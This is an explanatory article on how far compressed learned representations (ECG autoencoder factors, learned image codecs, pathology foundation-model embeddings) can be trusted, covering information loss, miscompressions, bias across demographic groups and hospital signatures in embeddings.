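# Trusting Compressed Learned Representations in Sensitive Applications, and What Readable Latent Features Give a Human Operator

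## What a compressed representation is and what relying on one involves

A latent representation, or latent code, is a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces from an input such as an image, a heartbeat or a page of text. Later steps use this list instead of the input, and it is usually far shorter. Researchers have built such codes for medical recordings, faces and film viewers' tastes, and have based predictions on them. Many also believe that a code deserves more trust when it is compact, or when each number in it matches something a person can name. That belief matters most where a wrong decision hurts someone, as in medicine, credit, identifying people and overseeing AI models.

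An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. With the usual 12 leads sampled 500 times a second, one recording contains about 60,000 numbers (Harvey, Shomaji and colleagues, 2025, *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks*). In *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) at University Medical Center Utrecht reduced each recording to one typical heartbeat and trained a network to compress that heartbeat into 32 numbers. They trained it on 1,144,331 heartbeats from 251,473 patients. The network used only 21 of the 32 numbers, and the team named the result the FactorECG.

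The team then fed these numbers to standard statistical models. One model estimates whether the heart pumps out less than 35% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, which doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find out. Researchers have since used the same 21 numbers to predict which heart-failure patients will not respond to cardiac resynchronization, in which an implanted pacemaker makes both lower chambers contract together. A doctor who follows either estimate is relying on 21 numbers that doctors did not choose.

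### How a network arrives at the numbers

The basic model is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns the input $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder produces an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the input from $z$ alone. The difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, in its simplest form the sum of squared differences, $\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this error, without labels. Since the code is much smaller than the input, it cannot hold everything, and training tends to keep the information that most reduces the error.

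In a plain autoencoder, a slight change to one number in the code can transform the rebuilt image. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which smooths the code by adding noise during training. For each latent dimension (each number in the code), the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The decoder then rebuilds the input from the sampled values $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, so neighboring codes have to rebuild to similar inputs.

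Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable weight, β, to the quantity that training maximizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, averaged over the noisy draws. The second term penalizes information in the code. Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution for this input, $p(z)$ is a fixed bell curve that is the same for every input, and $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $q(z|x)$ departs from $p(z)$. If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every input, the penalty is zero and the code carries no information about the input. To make the code carry information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or shrink the noise, and either change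 increases the penalty.

The penalty for a single dimension is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. For instance, a dimension with mean $\mu = 2$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ has a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). The training objective multiplies this penalty by β. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and Higgins and colleagues proposed that a higher β would push independent factors in the data into separate dimensions.

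In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues looked at why this might happen. They trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four dimensions, while the β-VAE, with β at 150, used two. In another experiment they gave a simplified model the true factors behind images of small white shapes and gradually let it retain more information about them. At 3.1 nats, only position was correct in the rebuilt images. Size was also correct at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8.

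Position comes first in that order because putting a shape in the wrong place causes more pixel error than putting it at the wrong angle. The objective contains no term for the later decision, so if that decision depended on rotation, even a well-organized 10-nat code would be useless for it.

There is no correct β either. Higgins and colleagues used 250 on celebrity faces and 5 on chairs. In *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants of the electrocardiogram*, Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025) compressed heartbeats into 20 factors, tried seven values of β from 0.1 to 10, and settled on 0.25. These values aren't comparable across studies because the reconstruction terms have different scales. Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues chose theirs partly by how accurately the model reconstructed the heartbeats and partly by looking at how each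 factor changed the drawn trace, so human judgment of readability helped select the model.

Many codes in use are embeddings, which are latent representations taken from a large pretrained model and reused for other tasks. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes early cases, including lists of numbers for words that a single system shared across tagging, name recognition and parsing. A hospital might now take embeddings of its scans from a model that someone else trained and fit a small classifier to them. Such an embedding often comes without a decoder, so the hospital can't rebuild the scan to see what the embedding left out. The model also may not have been trained to give each number a meaning, although researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to extract nameable features from such models afterwards.

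### Terms for testing a code

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For the pacemaker question, *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.67 for the 21 factors in 161 patients from the University of Virginia, compared with 0.51 for the American Heart Association's criteria for left bundle branch block, a conduction fault. At 0.67, the factors still ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order.

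A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation to test what can be read from it. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) predicted patients' sex from an ECG code with an AUROC of 0.84 using a linear model and 0.90 using a non-linear network. The code therefore held some information about sex that the linear model could not extract. Both results concern what is *encoded*, meaning what the code contains. Information counts as *used* only if altering or removing it changes the decision.

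To test whether a model uses a latent value, an engineer has to intervene by setting or removing the value, then observe what changes in the output. For example, the engineer could set the factor for the width of the heartbeat's main spike to its average and see whether the predicted risk drops. The pictures that usually accompany these codes show only how changing a factor affects the decoder's drawing. Van de Leur's team set all factors to zero, which gives the average heartbeat, then moved one factor from −5 to 5 and plotted the decoder's output. The risk score comes from a separate model, so the plot doesn't show whether that model responds to the factor.

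A faithful explanation states what actually produced the model's output, whether or not it sounds plausible. "High risk because the main spike is wide" is faithful only if the width raised the score. Van de Leur and colleagues give an example of how heatmaps, which highlight the stretch of an ECG that mattered to a network, can mislead. If a heatmap highlights the main spike, the cause could be the spike's height, its shape or something else, and a cardiologist will tend to assume it was the feature they already had in mind.

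### Who claimed what for these codes

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2012 that an AI can understand the world only if it learns to disentangle the factors hidden in raw data. A representation is disentangled when each latent dimension carries information about at most one underlying factor. Higgins and colleagues gave the example of classifying apples. If separate dimensions encode shape, size and color, a classifier that relies on shape works equally well on small green apples and big red ones. They inferred that such a representation is robust, and also that it is interpretable because a very simple classifier can use it. But they had assumed at the outset that the factors were interpretable. They also warned that statistically independent dimensions may not correspond to real factors.

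Whitney's MIT thesis, *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), treats disentanglement, interpretability and compactness as different goals. The most disentangled code for stock prices might contain one number that blends news sentiment, consumer confidence and the odds of a rate rise. That number could be the best single axis for prediction and still be harder to understand than three separate numbers. The thesis uses "compact" to mean only that a representation takes up few bits, which is useful because it forces a model to drop unimportant detail.

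The medical literature has been optimistic that compressed representations can help explain decisions. Van Steenkiste, Deschrijver and Dhaene (2019), in *Generating an Explainable ECG Beat Space With Variational Auto-Encoders*, wrote that a decision could be traced back to independent and explainable parameters. *Joint optimization of a β-VAE for ECG task-specific feature extraction* (2023) proposes to improve explainability by shrinking the representation to a size "more manageable for human assessment". A smaller representation is quicker to look through, but its individual numbers may still mean nothing to a cardiologist.

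The most systematic early evidence concerns fairness. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Abbati and colleagues used the codes from 12,600 trained models to predict one factor of an image while treating another as sensitive. They measured how far the predictions shifted when only the sensitive factor changed. Although the two factors were independent by construction, the shift reached 15–25% on five of seven datasets. For all but one of the disentanglement scores, codes that scored higher tended to show smaller shifts.

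This is encouraging, but the images showed simple shapes, toys and cars, which are a long way from a loan decision. The paper cautions that a different set of models might give a different relationship. The result also relies heavily on the independence assumption. In real credit records, repayment and group membership may well be correlated. A classifier can then gain accuracy by using the sensitive dimension, even if the code separates it neatly.

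*Enhancing Neural Network Explainability with Variational Autoencoders* reports work at NASA's Langley Research Center on explainable features that might one day support certifiable algorithms for small drones. Tran, Dolph and Zhao trained a model with 32 latent dimensions on celebrity faces. Fourteen dimensions visibly changed the face, and some isolated a single feature quite cleanly, such as hair length or the presence of sunglasses. Two controlled the smile, but one of these also changed skin tone and facial hair, and the other also changed skin tone and the width of the face. They concluded that the approach was not yet applicable to a critical system.

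Broader tests have given the general claim less support. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no sign that disentangled codes reduce the number of examples later tasks need. They also proved a limit on what unlabeled data can reveal about the factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) still describes the practical benefits of the generative approach as inconsistent. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) does link disentanglement to interpretability and robustness, but it also reports that current methods may not work on tabular data, the form that most credit records take.

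In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) found that disentanglement correlated with interpretability but had no consistent relation to the quality of the recommendations. They scored interpretability with a formula, without asking people to interpret the representations. The formula rewards codes in which different factors depend on different dimensions, and it uses the same classifiers as the disentanglement score, so some correlation between the two scores is almost built in.

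### Five promises in one claim

"This code is trustworthy because it is compact and readable" bundles together several promises, and evidence for one of them often does duty for the rest. For the ECG case they come apart like this:

- The code keeps what matters. Whatever in the heartbeat bears on the decision survives the compression.
- The factors are real. They reflect something about hearts, and a second training run would find them again.
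- People can read them. A cardiologist shown a factor can tell what it stands for and predict what changing it would do.
- The decision used them. When the system cites a factor, that factor moved the score.
- People decide better. Doctors with access to the factors make fewer mistakes than doctors who see only the score.

The Utrecht study has good evidence on part of the first promise. Its estimate of weak pumping reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.91 for a network with no such bottleneck. That comparison measures the model's accuracy, so it doesn't test the last promise, which is a benefit to the doctor. The decision step brings back some of the opacity. For weak pumping, the team used boosted decision trees, which sum the outputs of many small trees, and needed a separate attribution method to estimate how much each factor contributed.

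### What an operator needs from the code

An operator is anyone who uses, overrides, audits or answers for a system's decisions, and these jobs call for different things.

*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* observes that doctors may hesitate to act when they can't tell whether a model relied on a real feature of the heart or on an artifact. A cardiologist deciding whether to override one patient's result needs information about that patient. If the patient's factor values are readable and faithful, they help much more than an average over thousands of other patients.

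An auditor wants that average. Van de Leur's team found that ST elevation, a raised segment of the trace that can signal a heart attack, was an important predictor of weak pumping. They could see this only by looking across the whole system, and they said it might limit the model's use in the general population.

Someone monitoring a system after installation watches for change, such as when the hospital buys new ECG machines. For this, the numbers in the representation only need to be stable, and it hardly matters whether anyone can say what each one represents.

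Giving reasons to a person affected by a decision is probably the most demanding task. The review *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* connects this task with European data protection law, which supports rights to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and to human review of it. A patient told only that "Factor 10 was high" has nothing to contest, and a fluent explanation about the heart is worse if it does not describe how the model reached its decision.

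The first checks cover what the compression discarded, what else the code carries, and whether retraining would find the same factors. The next checks cover whether people can read the factors and whether the decision used them, including in systems designed around named concepts or sparse features. The last check is whether people then make better decisions. It comes last because a good result is hard to interpret if an earlier check has failed.

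## Checking what the compression has discarded

To check whether a code kept what a decision needs, someone has to make the decision with and without the compression and compare the results. Developers usually judge the loss by reconstruction error, but that error can be small even when the code has dropped something the decision depends on.

### What the training objective rewards

Engineers who design image codecs (paired encoders and decoders for storing and sending pictures) write the trade-off as a rate-distortion objective. Training minimizes

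$$D(x, \hat{x}) + \lambda R(\hat{z})$$

where $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are again the original and the rebuilt version, and $\hat{z}$ is the code after rounding, which lets a computer store it as bits. The distortion $D$ is the reconstruction error, usually averaged over the pixels. The rate $R$ is the number of bits the code takes up, and λ sets the price of a bit. A higher λ gives smaller files and rougher pictures. The VAE objective has the same structure, with its penalty on information as the rate.

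Encoding a detail lowers this objective only if it reduces the distortion by more than λ times the bits it takes. Distortion is averaged over all the values in an input, and training averages it again over all the inputs, so encoding a faint, brief or rare detail reduces it very little.

Suppose a heartbeat consists of 512 time points in 8 leads, or 4,096 values, and one lead has a notch 0.1 millivolts high that lasts 10 milliseconds. At 400 samples a second, the notch covers four values. Erasing it completely adds 4 × 0.1 / 4,096, or about 0.0001 millivolts, to the mean absolute error for that heartbeat. The best ECG model discussed below has a typical error of 0.006 millivolts, so losing the notch would raise the error by less than 2%. If one patient in a thousand has such a notch, the effect on the average over all patients is a thousand times smaller. Squared error gives faint details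 even less weight, because squaring shrinks small differences relative to large ones.

Some evidence suggests that parts of a code that barely affect reconstruction can still matter. In *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Utrecht network on heartbeats from 41,581 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Eleven of its 32 latent dimensions hardly varied from person to person. An engineer pruning the code by its effect on the reconstructed heartbeat would probably drop those 11. But when the team searched the genome for locations associated with each dimension, 73 of the 164 they found came from those 11. Higher values on two of the 11 were also associated with about a quarter lower risk of cardiovascular death, although only 187 participants had died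 of it. The 11 correlate with other dimensions, so the remaining 21 may hold part of the same signal.

In *Benchmarking Neural Image Compression with DCT-Based Spectral Diagnostics*, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much fine detail image codecs lose. They compressed test images made of striped patterns of known frequency and checked how much of each pattern came back. At about 1 bit per pixel, compared with 24 for an ordinary uncompressed color photo, three older families of learned codec returned only 2–23% of the amplitude of the finest patterns. Between 80% and 97% of the energy in the rebuilt fine patterns was at the wrong frequency, so these codecs were also producing detail that the originals didn't contain. Two newer learned codecs, TCM and FTIC, had wrong-frequency energy within the range of conventional codecs. In real photographs, the damage was worst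 on repetitive structures such as lace, mesh and the slats of building facades, and because it is so local, an average over a whole dataset understates it.

### Testing the decision instead of the error

The more informative test is to train two classifiers of the same design, for the same task and on the same patients, one using the original inputs and the other using the reconstructions. If the second does worse on new patients by more than chance would explain, the compression has removed information relevant to the task. The reconstructions are the same size as the original inputs, so neither input size nor classifier design can explain the gap.

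The reasoning rests on a basic result in information theory. If $y$ is the outcome to be predicted and $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another, then

$$I(y; \hat{x}) \le I(y; z) \le I(y; x)$$

Neither encoding nor decoding can add information about the outcome, and either can lose some. Another classifier, trained on the code itself, helps show where a loss occurred. Kalmykov and colleagues found that the loss can occur in the decoder. By retraining only the decoders, they cut the misplaced energy in their test image by 90–99.8% without changing the stored bits. However, they trained and tested the decoders on the same pattern, so the gain may not carry over to other images.

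A hospital that adds compression in front of a classifier it already uses should test that classifier without retraining it. A drop in accuracy then reflects both the information lost and the classifier's lack of training on compressed inputs. Retraining removes much of the second effect. *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier work on everyday photographs in which fine-tuning on compressed images recovered much of the lost accuracy.

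The engineer has to repeat the comparison for each task, since a code may keep what reveals a patient's age and lose what reveals an irregular heart rhythm. The engineer also has to repeat it for each group of people the system will serve, and should look at the inputs with the worst results. *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026), a study of microscope slides of tissue, reports minimum as well as average quality. Codecs pretrained on general images and codecs trained on pathology slides had similar average scores for structural similarity, but the pretrained codecs had the better minimum, so a laboratory looking only at the averages would have had little reason to prefer them.

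### The electrocardiogram study

Patlatzoglou and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,169,387 recordings from 189,542 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and added 2,202,555 recordings from primary care in Minas Gerais, Brazil. Each ten-second recording contained 4,096 time points in 8 leads, or 32,768 values. Software aligned the heartbeats in each recording and took their median, which gave one typical beat of 512 time points in 8 leads, or 4,096 values. A VAE then reduced the beat to 80 latent dimensions.

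This compression scored close to perfect on reconstruction, but some of the signal may still be missing. The median correlation between original and rebuilt heartbeats was 1.00, and the error was 0.006 millivolts. The correlation is rounded, so it could be as low as 0.995, which would mean that about 1% of the variation in the signal is missing. Because it is a median, up to half of the heartbeats could have scored lower.

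An earlier stage of the study had already shown how little can be learned from such correlations. The team trained four versions of the VAE on the Boston recordings, allowing the code to hold 25, 50, 100 or 200 nats of information. From the smallest code to the largest, the correlation rose only from 0.98 to 0.99, while the average error of a non-linear network predicting patients' ages from the code fell from 9.71 years to 8.52.

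For the main comparison, they predicted three things from the final 80-dimension code and from less compressed versions of the same recordings.

| Input | Model | Error in age (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Death within five years (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second recording | Deep network | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Median heartbeat | Deep network | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Rebuilt median heartbeat | Deep network | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
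| 80 latent dimensions | Non-linear network | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 80 latent dimensions | Linear model | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 80 latent dimensions | SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

SCAN, the symbol-concept association network, is the most explainable of these models. It is a second VAE that links the latent dimensions to a clinical label in both directions, so it can predict age from a heartbeat and also draw how the typical heartbeat changes with age. A linear model can only predict the label, although its weights show how each dimension contributed to a patient's result.

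The deep network did worse on rebuilt heartbeats than on the original median heartbeats, by an average of 5.19% across the tasks. The non-linear network given only the 80-number code did about as well as the deep network given the rebuilt heartbeats. This suggests that the decoder lost little more information, and that what the code contained limited accuracy.

Making the decision rule readable reduced performance more than compression did. With the same 80 numbers, the linear model did 11.22% worse than the non-linear network, and SCAN lost a further 5.33%. For age, the error grew by 3.26 years from the top of the table to the bottom, with compression accounting for 0.73 years and the two readable models for 2.38. For mortality, AUROC fell by 0.15, and the readable models accounted for 0.09 of that.

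These average percentages are a bit hard to interpret because they mix errors in years with AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. When the mortality AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.76, the relative drop is 6%, but the model loses 16% of its margin over guessing.

A hospital could therefore accept the loss of information from compression and still not get a readable decision. The non-linear network keeps most of the accuracy, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues call it a black box like any other. The information the linear model misses is probably spread over combinations of dimensions, which a weighted sum can't pick up. This may also help explain why the Utrecht team's estimate of weak pumping, which used non-linear boosted trees, lost so little accuracy.

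Some information was lost before the VAE was applied. Taking the median beat discards the heart rate and any variation between beats, and AUROC for mortality dropped from 0.87 to 0.84 at that step. The team also excluded 6.7% of the Boston recordings because the signal was poor or the software classed the heartbeat as anomalous. The study's results therefore don't show how the code performs on such recordings, and a hospital would have to decide what to do with the patients they come from. An audit that starts from the median beat will miss both the information discarded in computing it and the excluded recordings.

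### When losing detail may help

Predictions were more stable when the network was trained on heartbeats rebuilt by the VAE. The deep network trained on original median heartbeats performed 9.15% worse on rebuilt ones, and its predictions for the two versions correlated at 0.85. The network trained on rebuilt heartbeats performed about equally well on both, and its predictions correlated at 0.98. The network trained on the originals evidently depended on details that the VAE removes.

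The discarded details may not be worth keeping. Patlatzoglou and colleagues mention pacemaker spikes and the faint, rapid signals that muscles produce, either of which might correlate with age or illness in the training data. A network could use a pacemaker spike to guess that a patient is old without learning anything about how the heart ages. Their experiments can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from such correlations. All the results in the table come from Boston patients, so a good next step would be to repeat the comparison at another hospital. If the discarded details were useful mostly because of correlations specific to the Boston data, the original signal's advantage should shrink there.

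They also caution that three common tasks may not represent every heart condition. Age, sex and mortality show up in many parts of the trace. Compression might impair detection much more for a disease that shows up in one small wave, for the reason given in the notch example.

How much a loss matters depends partly on what the code replaces. Doctors normally measure a few intervals and angles rather than using all 32,768 values. Yeung and colleagues compared how well their 32 latent dimensions and seven such measurements predicted MRI measures of the heart. The latent dimensions explained more of the variation in every MRI measure. Together with age and sex, they explained about half of the variation in the mass of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They explained only 14% of the variation in ejection fraction, the share of blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat.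 So a code can improve on standard measurements and still be a weak basis for a particular judgment.

### Losses that fall on one group

A code can lose more information about some people than about others without the usual quality scores showing it. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine learned image codecs on faces. They trained the codecs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which more than 70% of the faces are white, and on two racially balanced collections. The test images were labeled for racial group and for features such as skin type, eye shape and hair type.

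On two standard measures of image quality, the results were nearly identical for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. A third measure, designed to track human perception, came out slightly worse for African faces. The team could see African faces grow lighter as the files got smaller, but none of the three measures reflected this.

To quantify the change, they trained classifiers to recognize each feature in the original photographs and then applied them to the rebuilt ones. They defined bias as the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups:

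$$\text{Bias} = \max_{a,b}\,[\text{Acc}(a) - \text{Acc}(b)]$$

At low bitrates, accuracy on skin type fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the other groups. Accuracy on eye shape fell for Asian faces. The pattern appeared in all nine codecs, but its severity depended on the design. Codecs with diffusion decoders, which build an image by gradually removing noise, did worst on skin type and best on eye shape. HiFiC, whose decoder is a generative adversarial network (trained against a second network that detects fakes), showed the reverse, so choosing a codec by skin type alone would have meant choosing the worst one for eye shape.

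The classifiers might have been at fault rather than the codecs, so the team also asked people to label a subset of the images. At the lowest bitrate, people's ability to identify the original skin type of African faces dropped by 32%, so the codec had changed how the faces looked. The classifiers' performance dropped even further, and blur seems to be part of the reason. When the team blurred the original photographs, the skin-type classifier switched more than 30% of African faces to a skin type uncommon in their group, compared with at most 6% for the other groups. A test that relies on a classifier trained only on sharp originals can therefore overstate how much the compression removed.

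Balancing the training data by race did not solve the problem. One balanced collection, FaceARG, reduced the bias at intermediate bitrates in one of the codecs. The other, FairFace, did not reduce the bias and in some cases made it worse. Even a codec trained only on African faces lightened some of them, possibly because it fitted the most common skin type within that group. Training only on faces with the darkest skin type helped considerably. But few photo collections have labels for skin type, and there would soon be too few images to train a separate codec for every combination of features.

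These images were 64 × 64 pixels and extremely compressed, in some cases to about 0.02 bits per pixel, so the numbers don't carry over to ordinary photographs or hospital scans. The equal quality scores are a warning that applies more widely. Here the code lost a feature it should have kept, so a different test is needed to detect unwanted demographic information, such as researchers have found in chest X-ray embeddings.

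### Reconstructions that are plausible and wrong

A heavily compressed JPEG has visible blocks and smears, so the viewer can tell that detail is missing. Learned codecs can fail without these visible signs. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, introduced the word "miscompression" for a reconstruction whose meaning differs from that of the original. Their test is whether a person would describe the relevant part of the reconstruction differently from the same part of the original.

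In one example, HiFiC changed a printed number from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The new digits were clear, and Google's text-recognition software read the wrong number too. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so nobody would have relied on them.

Codecs like HiFiC make this kind of error because their training rewards realistic pictures as well as accurate ones. If the code doesn't contain enough information to tell a 6 from a 5, a sharp guess looks more realistic than a blur. The more weight the training gives to realism, the more freely the decoder can make up details. Hofer and Böhme inspected 552 images and found miscompressions in all five codecs they tried, even those with no generative part.

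They sort the errors by what happened to the signal:

- *Amplitude*: brightness, color or fine texture changes. A car's brake lights went dark, and the cross disappeared from a church tower.
- *Geometry*: something shifts, turns or loses its outline. The nose and chin of a person in profile pointed in a different direction.
- *Shape*: contours change. An 8 on a camera lens became a 6, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones, which give drivers a different instruction.

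Any of these gets an extra flag if it affects a symbol, such as a letter, a road sign or a wedding ring, because a tiny change can reverse a symbol's meaning.

*Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (Hofer and Böhme, 2025) reports the first large count of miscompressions. Three trained labelers spent ten months comparing originals with compressed versions from six codecs, and marked 18,019 miscompressions. Roughly half of the images contained at least one at about 0.25 bits per pixel, and one in five did at about 0.75. These rates are probably too high for everyday photographs, because the researchers had first removed 912 images that seemed unlikely to show the problem. The labelers agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.43 on a shared sample, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

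The reference software for JPEG AI, one of the six codecs, produced miscompressions in 64.5% of images at the lower setting and 16.5% at the higher one. JPEG AI is the first international standard for image coding learned end to end. The JPEG committee, which also created the original format, approved it for publication in January 2025 (JPEG, 2025). A JPEG AI file is essentially a latent code, and the committee intends it to serve computer vision systems as well as human viewers. The committee's overview of the standard lists visual surveillance among the industries that will benefit, along with digital media and cloud storage. Hofer and Böhme had argued in 2024 that learned compression was not ready for public surveillance or self-driving cars, because saving bandwidth does not justify the risk of wrongful convictions and fatal accidents.

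People can also misread where the errors come from. In *When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026), 115 participants compared original images with altered versions. They rated miscompressed images about one point higher on a six-point scale of how likely the differences were to cause misunderstandings. They were also more inclined to attribute the differences to deliberate editing and less inclined to attribute them to distortion. In a court case or an insurance claim, someone who sent an unedited photograph could be accused of tampering with it. The participants were computer science undergraduates and the researchers picked the images by hand, so the size of the effect may not generalize. But the participants could see the original next to the altered version, and an operator watching a surveillance feed usually can't.

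The best time to catch a miscompression is during encoding, while the original is still available. Hofer and Böhme suggest running a detector then and giving more bits to the regions where it finds a problem. For printed text, the detector could be ordinary text recognition applied to both the original and the compressed version. Once the original is gone, nobody can reliably tell a miscompressed detail from a real one. The decoder can produce a clean, lifelike heartbeat or scan that differs from the patient's recording, so an operator can't reliably judge the output's accuracy by looking at it.

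### Evidence from medical images

Hospitals have been more cautious than the makers of consumer software. *A Survey on Medical Image Compression* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that medical images often need lossless or nearly lossless compression, depending on the type of scan and its purpose. Conventional codecs behave predictably, which makes quality assurance easier. Learned codecs depend on their training data and are hard to interpret, which complicates validation and regulatory clearance.

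Hofer and Böhme (2026) cite a more favorable study by Cardenuto and colleagues, who found that learned compression reduced the evidential value of medical images in science no more than conventional compression did at the same bitrate. That finding concerns images as scientific evidence, though, and a diagnosis may depend on different details.

The results for brain tumors are more worrying. *MRIComp4Flow* (2026) describes a generative model that synthesizes MRI volumes from compressed data. To check whether tumors survived, the researchers ran the winning program from a 2025 tumor-outlining competition on the synthesized volumes and compared its outlines with those from uncompressed images. For the tumor core, the agreement was only 0.238 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The paper attributes this to aggressive compression, which mainly damages small, detailed structures, and names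 it as the main clinical limitation. Part of the disagreement may instead come from the synthesis. The score also measures agreement between two sets of computer-drawn outlines, so it doesn't show how accurate either set is.

In ultrasound, the position of an outline can matter more than its overall fit, because a surgeon may steer an instrument by it. *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* therefore evaluates codecs by how well a network outlines anatomy in the compressed images. It measures both the overlap between the predicted and true regions and the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which is how far apart the two outlines are after excluding the largest 5% of distances. Overlap alone is not enough because a predicted region can bulge several millimeters too far on one side and barely lower the overlap score.

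## Checking for hospital signatures and recoverable private data

A code can lose details that a decision needs and still hold unwanted information. Training without labels tends to keep whatever recurs in the data and helps with the training task. The color of a laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as tumors do, so the code may keep it too.

Unwanted information can also take up very little space. Identifying one of five hospitals takes about 2.3 bits, while an embedding usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. An embedding of a short text may even be larger than the text itself. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into 1,536 numbers, which take up 6,144 bytes at 32 bits each, while an 80-character sentence takes up about 80 bytes. An operator therefore can't assume that the sentence was lost for lack of space.

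A compressed representation can retain information about the hospital that supplied the data, and this can lead to a wrong diagnosis. It can also retain enough about a patient to identify them even after the hospital has removed their name.

### Hospital signatures in pathology embeddings

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slides a little differently, so one hospital's images may look more purple than another's. A pathology foundation model is a large network, pretrained on millions of these images, that turns a small square of a slide (a patch) into an embedding. Any classifier built on the embeddings can inherit a flaw in the foundation model.

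De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used ten public models to embed 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centers. A linear classifier predicted the center with 93–99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69–83%. Some patches may not show enough to identify the cancer type, which would limit the second figure regardless of differences between hospitals.

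These accuracies show that the embeddings encode the hospital. To find out whether the hospital or the disease matters more to how a model arranges its embeddings, the team defined a robustness index. For every patch, they found the $k$ nearest neighbors among the other embeddings and computed

$$R_k = \frac{\text{neighbors with the same disease}}{\text{neighbors from the same hospital}}$$

with both counts added up over all patches and $k$ set to 50. Above 1, disease matters more. Below 1, the hospital does.

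Here is a small example with invented counts. A lung cancer patch from Hospital A has these ten nearest neighbors:

| | Hospital A | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 |
| Other cancers | 3 | 2 |

Five neighbors share the disease and seven share the hospital, so the index for this patch is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than its predecessor, Phikon, which scored 0.84. Even with Virchow2, the linear classifier identified the center with 96% accuracy, so a score above 1 doesn't mean the hospital signature is gone.

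The signature also affected the classifier's mistakes. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbors, and examined the neighbors that led to each wrong label. For the two cancer types with patches from all five centers, about a fifth of these neighbors would have come from the patch's own center if centers made no difference. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbors came from the patch's own center.

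### The PathoROB benchmark

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a public benchmark, PathoROB, covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. All 20 models tested had robustness problems.

PathoROB instead computes the index from only the neighbors that match on either disease or hospital, but not both. The other neighbors don't help separate the effect of disease from the effect of hospital. The index is the share of the remaining neighbors that match on disease. In the invented example, one neighbor matches only on disease and three match only on hospital, so the index is 1/4, or 0.25. This version runs from 0 to 1 and its break-even point is 0.5, so its scores are not comparable with the January 2025 ones. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark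 for prostate cancer models.

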